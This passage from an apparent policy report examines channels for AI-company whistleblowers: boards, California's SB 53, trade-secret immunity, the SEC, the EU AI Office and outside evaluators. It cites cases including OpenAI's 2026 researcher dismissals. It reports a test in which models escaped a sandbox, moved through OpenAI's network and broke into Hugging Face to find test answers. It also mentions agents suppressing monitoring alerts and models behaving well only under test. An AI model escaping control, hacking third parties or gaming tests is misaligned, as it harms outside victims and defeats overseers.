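The directors had plenty of detail, but much of it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Most or all of the screenshots came from her, and Sutskever had not checked several of her accounts with the other executives involved. One concerned the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. He said he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters. The agreement between Murati and Sutskever was therefore weaker evidence than two independent accounts would have been.

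On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and removed him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, as directors. Fortune (2025) describes the mass employee revolt that followed and Altman's brief move to Microsoft. On 21 November the board agreed to take him back. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Sutskever, who by then supported Altman's return, also left the board, and left the company the following May.

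A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or security.

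Fortune reported that Altman's initial dismissal was attributed to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly on AI safety. This is closer to the review's account than it seems, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety either, even if no particular product alarms them. Still, the committee that commissioned the review belonged to a board formed as part of Altman's return, and it released only a summary.

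WilmerHale's criticism of the process is reasonable, and Sutskever also called the process rushed, blaming the directors' inexperience. But a fuller inquiry would have meant questioning more executives, and Altman would probably have heard about it. The directors were able to dismiss the chief executive based on a confidential warning, but they could not make the decision last once the staff turned against it.

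### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and research secrets. By his own account, he first showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, and sent it to a couple of directors only after a serious security incident. The directors then pressed management about security, and the company gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

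OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He says the alleged leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company told him it would have given him only a warning if not for the security memo. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, concludes that if this is true, OpenAI punished him for whistleblowing. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his departure and disputes his description of its security.

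If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the directors read the warning and questioned management, as intended. His trouble came from management, who knew he had sent it. SB 53 did not exist at the time. Under the Act, he would first have had to show reasonable cause to believe that weak security threatened harm on the Act's scale, and possibly that a director counts as "a person with authority over" an employee. If he did, the remark he reports about the memo would be strong evidence that it contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have dismissed him over the shared document alone. A similar dispute has since arisen over three employees OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

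### Evidence from ordinary company hotlines

Two cases at one company can't show how internal reporting usually turns out. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports filed with more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of internal reporting hotlines, whose system Anthropic also uses. US law has required public companies to have an internal reporting system since 2002, but a company can meet the requirement on paper and ignore the system. Stubben and Welch therefore measured how actively each company used its system, based on the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them.

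Companies that received more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. In that version, an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use went with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less in settlements the following year. Over three years, it went with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements. There was no evidence that busier hotlines went with more reports to regulators.

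Companies that receive more internal reports tend to face fewer lawsuits, although one might expect more complaints to mean more wrongdoing. Stubben and Welch (2018) argue in *Harvard Business Review* that every large organisation has plenty of problems that managers can't see. The number of reports then depends mainly on whether employees know about the hotline and trust it, and an early report gives managers time to fix a problem before it ends in court. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many leadership teams aimed for zero reports, but a company can reach that goal by not telling its staff about the hotline.

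The data show an association that may not be causal, since well-run companies may encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for separate reasons. The reports also covered subjects far from AI safety. Of all the reports, 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Fines and lawsuits are a poor measure of how a company handles a danger that breaks no law, so an AI developer could ignore every warning about its models for years and still have few of either.

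Stubben and Welch found that companies use their hotlines less when they are growing fast or when their managers are well insulated from shareholders. The leading AI developers are growing fast, so a director at one of them who receives a quarterly briefing with no hotline reports should probably ask how many employees know the hotline exists.

### What a board can do with a warning

Unlike any outside recipient, a company's directors can find out exactly who saw a worrying test result and ask each of them about it, including those who chose not to report. They could therefore pool the judgments of all ten engineers in the earlier example, whereas an attorney general would usually have only one report to screen. A board can also have a release held back within a day.

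In practice, directors would have to rely on management to arrange this, and the engineers would know that their answers might reach the people who decide their pay. The engineers would also make some of the same mistakes, and many own shares whose value depends on the next release. The employee revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 shows how strongly staff can side with their chief executive. If a board stops a release, the company also immediately loses revenue and ground to rivals.

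Even at Anthropic, which tells its board about every Risk Report, the chief executive and the responsible officer normally decide whether a report is adequate and what to do about the models it covers before they inform the board. Directors must approve a report beforehand only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already about as dangerous. An employee who objects to a release may therefore need to reach a director before the next quarterly update.

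A board is therefore a good first recipient for a problem that management would want to fix if it knew about it, but a much riskier one for a warning about management itself or about a danger that would be expensive to remove. Anthropic has tried to reduce the commercial pressure through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors and, over time, a majority. The trustees receive the Risk Reports and can demand an outside review of them, but Anthropic has promised quarterly updates on staff reports only to the board.

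## Reporting to the attorney general and other authorities

An insider has good reason to take a warning outside the company if it concerns the company's leaders or a danger that would be expensive to remove. In California, the obvious recipient is the state attorney general. SB 53 protects some AI employees who report to that office, and an older whistleblower law protects the others on different terms.

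### Whom an employee may tell

The text that the California Legislature passed protects covered employees who take a warning to a federal authority or the state attorney general. Inside the company, it protects those who tell a superior, or a fellow covered employee who has the power to look into the problem or put it right. The company may not retaliate or use a contract or policy to block the report. Confiding in a friend on the product team whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents does not count as reporting to any of these recipients.

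All other employees depend on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, set out in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*. The section covers reports to a longer list of recipients, but only reports of suspected breaches of law.

| | SB 53 (section 1107.1) | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees | Any employee |
| Subject | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule |
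| Recipients outside the company | Attorney general, federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry |
| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | A superior, or any colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |

Section 1102.5 applies even if passing on the information is part of the employee's job, so being paid to write up bad results doesn't disqualify a tester from protection.

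SB 53 narrows the gap between the two laws by creating new legal duties for companies. LawAI lists several violations that any employee may now report, including making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and failing to follow the company's own published safety framework. An engineer outside the safety team might know that a model failed a dangerous-weapons test when the company's published summary implies that it passed. The engineer can't claim protection for reporting the danger, but can for reporting the summary, which would lead an investigator to the same test.

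SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the phrase may leave out members of Congress. Section 1102.5 partly fills this gap, since a congressional committee holding a hearing looks like a public body conducting an inquiry, but the employee would need to suspect a breach of law. An employee who writes privately to a senator about a danger that breaks no law may therefore not be protected.

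### After the report arrives

California's attorney general must run a whistleblower hotline, and SB 53 allows covered employees to use it. Under the rules reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, the office must refer each call to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. This works well enough for a complaint about unpaid wages, which an existing agency handles, but it is much less clear where the office should send a warning that a lawful model could help someone make a nerve agent. The attorney general's own staff would probably have to deal with it.

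During the "initial review" of a hotline call, the attorney general, or the agency that takes the referral, must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer. LawAI's objection that the routes to state authorities have no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality is therefore slightly too strong. However, the law doesn't define when the initial review ends, and it refers only to calls, so an employee who sends a letter may not get even this protection.

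SB 53 exempts a covered employee's report from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and other members of the public can't obtain it through a records request. The exemption doesn't cover reports that other employees make under section 1102.5, though the state may have other grounds for withholding them.

The attorney general may also forward a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The Act doesn't list exposure of the employee's identity among these risks, although it protects that identity in the attorney general's annual report. An employee who fears exposure should probably write the report on the assumption that officials outside the attorney general's office will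 read it.

Neither SB 53 nor the hotline law requires the attorney general to tell whistleblowers what happened with their reports. A company must send monthly updates on an internal report, so a whistleblower may hear more from their employer than from the state.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about these warnings. California's official calendar, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due that day. The report has to cover only warnings from covered employees that the office has reviewed, so it can omit unread warnings, and the Act doesn't require it to describe how the office responded. Because so few companies are subject to the Act, the office may also have to leave out most detail to keep the employees anonymous.

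### Weak points in California's route

SB 53 lets covered employees report dangers that break no law, but it gives the attorney general no new power to stop those dangers. The attorney general can partly make up for this by forwarding the report to legislators, who can change the law. California's general statutes on unfair business and public nuisance may also help, because they are broad enough that a prosecutor may find a violation even when the conduct doesn't break the AI-specific law. The attorney general's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relies on these statutes, but no court has yet accepted the argument.

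An official with the power to act still has to understand the warning. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite a survey of employees at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They give no sample size, and Koch founded the whistleblower support group that ran the survey, whose respondents may be more sceptical than most. Still, the unanimous result is a bad sign, because the channel depends on people choosing to use it. Ganz and Koch also report that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert, which would be a first step.

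Reports about the same event can go to different offices. Companies send reports of critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, while employees warn the attorney general. If a model deceived its monitors, and the company described the episode as minor while an engineer thought it was serious, nobody would necessarily compare the two accounts. Under an earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, the attorney general would have received the incident reports too.

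The separation isn't complete, because each office may pass reports to other state agencies. An employee can also report a breach of law directly to the Office of Emergency Services, since it is a government agency. The office must accept incident reports from members of the public, but the statute requires it to review only those from developers and makes reviewing the public's reports optional.

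Ganz and Koch hope that this office will force companies to report their risks in detail, so that employees don't have to. The Act gives it little power to do this. A developer must send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. The Act authorises the office to adopt regulations only to accept federal reporting rules as a substitute.

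SB 53 lets the state seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks the transparency rules, but the fine for retaliating against the employee who reports the breach is at most $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes. The California Department of Industrial Relations lists reinstatement and lost wages among the possible remedies for the employee, and under SB 53 a court may also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. A court order to stop the retaliation while the case continues stays in force even if the company appeals.

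An employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment, which can be difficult. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rules on proof would help someone in her position only if the Act covered the warning, and child safety concerns generally won't meet its threshold of more than 50 casualties. New York's law covers a significant danger to even one person, according to LawAI.

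Other people who could spot a danger have no protection under SB 53. LawAI points out that developers hire contractors for long engagements in important roles, and that to be protected, a contractor would have to persuade a court that the work amounted to employment. The Act also doesn't protect relatives, which may matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Ganz and Koch report that legislators cut the protections for outside evaluators at the last minute. A developer can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from warning the board or a regulator.

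In the spring of 2025, the bill had a higher threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but it counted any cyberattack, including one that a person directed (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The final Act halved the casualty threshold, excluded attacks under human direction and, after the late amendments, protected fewer people. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) goes a little too far in calling what remained an illusion. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered.

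### Trade secrets

An insider who describes an unreleased model to an official may be disclosing a trade secret. The company could sue, and in serious cases federal prosecutors can bring charges. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law for certain disclosures (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). The person must make the disclosure in confidence, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local government official or to an attorney, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal, so an employee who sues for retaliation can still use the evidence.

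The immunity applies to any individual, so contractors and evaluators have it even though SB 53 leaves them out, but it protects them only from trade-secret claims. A company can still end an evaluator's contract, and the provision doesn't expressly prevent a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement. It also doesn't excuse breaking into files. An employer that leaves notice of the immunity out of its confidentiality agreements can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who did not get the notice.

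A journalist is neither an official nor an attorney, so a disclosure to one fails the second condition. The first condition explains why Congress might draw the line there. Information is a trade secret only while it stays secret. An official who receives a model's design in confidence can check whether the company broke the law without destroying the secret, but a newspaper that prints the design destroys it, even if the reporter turns out to have been mistaken. Much the same reasoning favours a confidential recipient under the unilateralist's curse. This reasoning does not help an insider whose confidential report has led to no action.

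The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets mentions only suspected violations of law, which is a particular problem for AI warnings because the danger reported may be lawful. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a lawful danger to the attorney general, and the employee could argue that a trade-secret lawsuit over the report would be retaliation, which SB 53 forbids. It is safer to consult a lawyer first, which the immunity permits if the purpose is to report a suspected violation, and to identify any rule the company may have broken, such as the ban on misleading statements about risk.

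### The 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, weeks after the Right to Warn letter, a complaint from OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, became public. The whistleblowers alleged that the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up the payments that the SEC awards to successful whistleblowers. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, and the SEC had enforced it against a privately held company in 2023.

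The SEC has no authority over the safety of AI models, but it does have authority over contracts that stop people from talking to it. The whistleblowers' complaint about such contracts therefore had a legal basis that a complaint about the models would have lacked. It would also have helped any employee who later wanted to report something else.

The complaint has no known public outcome. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It had begun to back down on those terms in May, after the press reported on them, so the complaint did not prompt that change. The complaint may have had more influence in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, who took up the matter publicly, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers the following May. The complaint seems to have had visible effects only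 after it became public.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models ran in an isolated sandbox whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke in, using stolen credentials among other methods. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

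Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation around the start of September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 autonomous agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

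The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was entirely foreseeable and that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before it that its agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources. Boone's (2026) *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports the reply of an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified and pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

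The complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance statute, neither of which is specific to AI. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. It also demands that OpenAI change its practices under court order and surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which are bigger threats to a company of its size.

No public evidence shows that an insider's report started the case. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the investigation began after the attack, and the California Attorney General's press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes it as an investigation into that incident. Bonta told a conference on 30 September that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheng (2026),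 in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, connects this to safety warnings the companies themselves had issued. Much of the lawsuit's evidence, as Boone describes it, also comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its October admission that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

Public events are therefore enough to explain why the state acted, but an insider could also have helped. An employee could have told investigators which records to request without outsiders learning of it, since the state would have good reason to keep that confidential. The first annual report on covered employees' warnings may show whether any were made, but probably not whether they concerned OpenAI.

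The investigators' findings suggest how useful an early report could have been. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to them more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. Some employees presumably knew about the undisclosed incidents. One former employee had anticipated the general problem. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that models hacking through the infrastructure around them had been a focus of the work there, and that the difficulty of defending against it was one reason for leaving to start a company.

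An employee who had seen the warning signs in June would have had trouble meeting SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, but a report that OpenAI's public assurances were deceptive might have been easier to defend. Section 1102.5 covers suspected violations of any state statute, including the Unfair Competition Law. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe the assurances were false, but would not have had to predict a catastrophe.

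Bonta's office moved fairly quickly for a law enforcement agency, suing just under four months after OpenAI's announcement. A warning that loses 10% of its value each month, as assumed earlier, would still lose about a third in that time, and the lawsuit is only a request to a judge. This case also had advantages that an ordinary warning would lack. The harm had already happened, the victim had published an account of it, and other states were pressing for answers, as Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* records. Bonta also had unusual leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report, notes that he had approved OpenAI's 2025 restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments.

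In February, the same office received a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI disputed. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors normally follow this rule, which protects companies from unproven claims, but it also means that an insider who reports in confidence may see nothing for months and be unable to tell an active investigation from an abandoned one.

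### Reporting to the EU AI Office

Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders may take their concerns to Europe if no American authority has the expertise to handle them. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblowing tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, over an encrypted connection. They can then receive updates and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Investigators often need to ask such questions, and California's law leaves open how they could ask them of an anonymous whistleblower.

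The EU's AI Office has more direct powers over models than California's attorney general has. It can demand technical documents, evaluate a model itself and propose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

For an employee in San Francisco, though, the legal risks are greater. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the AI Office is neither. Section 1102.5 refers to "a government or law enforcement agency", which might or might not include a foreign one. Federal trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures to federal, state and local officials, so a confidential report to Brussels that included a model's technical details could expose the employee to a lawsuit at home. The EU is phasing in its own protection against retaliation, but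 it largely does not cover an American employer's decision to dismiss someone in California. An insider who uses the tool would do best to describe the breach and leave out the technical secrets, at least until the AI Office asks the company for them.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Separate laws protect private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but most AI dangers don't fit any of them.

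Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the same standard to people who work on AI. An employee could report a danger to public health, public safety or national security without identifying a broken law or estimating a death toll. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have worked with this standard for decades and have not required a catastrophe. They apply it to an employee who had noticed beforehand that OpenAI's test environment might fail and had told a government body. Current law leaves it unclear whether that person would be protected, but the bill would protect them if they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific.

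The bill would cover reports to federal regulators and law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. Including members of Congress would remove the doubt over whether a senator counts as a federal authority. The bill would also stop companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to take any dispute to private arbitration.

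In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Unlike SB 53, the amendment also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered it the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues say it protects reports both inside and outside the company, though with more reservations than they have about the other two.

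As of August 2026 all three were still proposals, and any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. A federal law could also weaken existing protections, because SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it. Ganz and Koch warn that a federal moratorium on state AI laws would remove the rights that insiders gained in California. An employee reporting to the attorney general would then have to rely on section 1102.5 and find a breach of some other law.

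## Reporting to safety institutes, evaluators and ombudspersons

Suppose an engineer finds that a new model can hide its actions from the software meant to monitor it. The company's directors would lose money by delaying the release. An attorney general's lawyers have no financial stake in the release, but they might need weeks to find someone who can tell them whether the finding matters. Professional AI evaluators could probably judge it in days, and those who are independent of the developer have no stake in the release either. Review helps most when the reviewer's errors are small and differ from the insiders', so in theory independent evaluators are the best people to receive the warning.

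The Right to Warn signatories asked for an independent expert organisation to receive warnings, but SB 53 doesn't provide one. Some existing organisations could receive them if insiders had a safe way to make contact.

### Government safety institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with no regulatory role over AI. Both test leading companies' models, mostly under voluntary agreements, and neither can force a company to hand over a model or hold back a release. Neither is known to run a reporting channel for company staff, though staff could still write to their researchers.

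Legal protection for the person who writes that letter depends on the country. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. Outside the company, protection is easiest to get for reports to a regulator on an official list of "prescribed persons", which as of 2025 did not include the institute. A report to the institute therefore falls under the stricter rules that also apply to a report to a newspaper. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must normally have told the employer first or have good reason to fear punishment for doing so. Telling the institute must also be reasonable in the circumstances, and a tribunal judging this considers who received the information, which should help a worker who chose the institute.

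For someone in California, CAISI is probably a safer choice than the British institute. As a federal body, it should count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, though no court has decided this. The federal trade-secret immunity can also cover reports to its officials, who commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authorisation. A Californian who writes to the British institute faces the same legal uncertainty as one who writes to Brussels.

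| Recipient | Protection for a covered employee in California | What it can do with a report |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Doubtful | Test the model if the company allows it; advise ministers |
| CAISI | Probable | Test the model if the company allows it; alert other federal agencies |
| Private evaluators | None under SB 53 | Test what their contract allows; publish, within its limits |

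An institute with testing access could check a tip without revealing it, which a prosecutor can't do. If an insider writes that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the institute can add a disguised test to its next round. The company sees one more test among many, and the institute gets its own evidence. This resembles the partly random audits that Richter and Kusner propose, in which routine checks hide the ones that a report prompted.

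But the institutes rely on companies to let them test models, and an institute that confronts a company with inside information may lose that access. When the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI in 2025, it described the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Insiders may reasonably wonder how hard such a body would press a company on their behalf.

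### The October 2026 dismissals

Private evaluators also have the expertise, and some already work with company staff every week. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees in a dispute over information they had passed to such groups.

The dispute grew out of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and also let in Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two groups had six days, and that critics faulted OpenAI for giving them so little time and access. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had supplied data from only a limited period and whether it had refused METR and Redwood anything. Three days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great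 idea. Under principles OpenAI published later that month, assessors would give the company time to fix problems before making them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

On 29 September executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

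On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust the work required. It later told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. In a 9 October statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

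The three researchers report being given different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over the way he had communicated with METR. He had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by people, says the reason given was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had failed to remove it after she asked them to.

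On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies with oversight of safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In it, they say they acted within the working norms of the time and deny leaking a story about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. They warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify cutting back its work with METR.

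Nobody disputes the researchers' roles, or that Korbak and Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation. But neither side has published the material the researchers shared or the rules OpenAI says they broke. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could have good security reasons to protect. OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR, and outsiders can't check a reason that Korbak says he heard only in conversation.

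The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, since Korbak could have been doing his job and still have sent METR something that nobody had cleared. ABC News reports that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, which suggests good faith but may also mean that Balesni was deciding alone what counted as sensitive. The dispute therefore depends on how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls them clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that employees are now left guessing what is allowed. A written record of what METR was entitled to see would settle most of this, and if OpenAI had no such record, dismissal looks like a harsh response to a misjudgment.

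*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a *Fortune* commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, takes the researchers' side. All three have an interest in the matter. Turner has worked inside a leading AI company, Koch founded AIWI, and Scorah co-founded Psst.org, another organisation that helps insiders. Their commentary adds useful details, such as Wang's statement that she opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Their central charge is that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for doing so. That assumes the sharing was the kind OpenAI had promised, which the company denies.

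California law would probably not have helped the three if METR was the reason, since METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not explain why, but anyone can set up such a group, and its staff, unlike federal officials, don't face a special criminal penalty for passing on what they hear.

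### What OpenAI's assessors may hear

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first outside assessors under the new arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and includes protocols for settling disputes and holding discussions with employees. METR is to examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. The dismissals therefore did not end OpenAI's work with METR, though the researchers had feared they would.

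Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. An employee with a worry might well approach them, since they have relevant expertise and work on site. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes them unsuitable for an insider who wants to stay anonymous.

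Approved employees can talk to Apollo, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and others that favour Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused. A tip can therefore still be useful by showing Apollo where to look, and readers can draw their own conclusions from a refusal.

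The bigger weakness is that OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors can talk to freely. Even if every approved employee is candid, OpenAI can leave out people who disagree. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

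The other pilots are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

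### Advisers who leave the decision to the insider

An insider who isn't sure whether a worry is justified may want a second opinion before deciding where to report it. AIWI offers one through a free service called Third Opinion. The insider writes in through an anonymous, encrypted tool and leaves out confidential information. AIWI's staff help turn the worry into a question that an outsider can answer and put it to independent experts. They then send the replies to the insider, who decides what to do.

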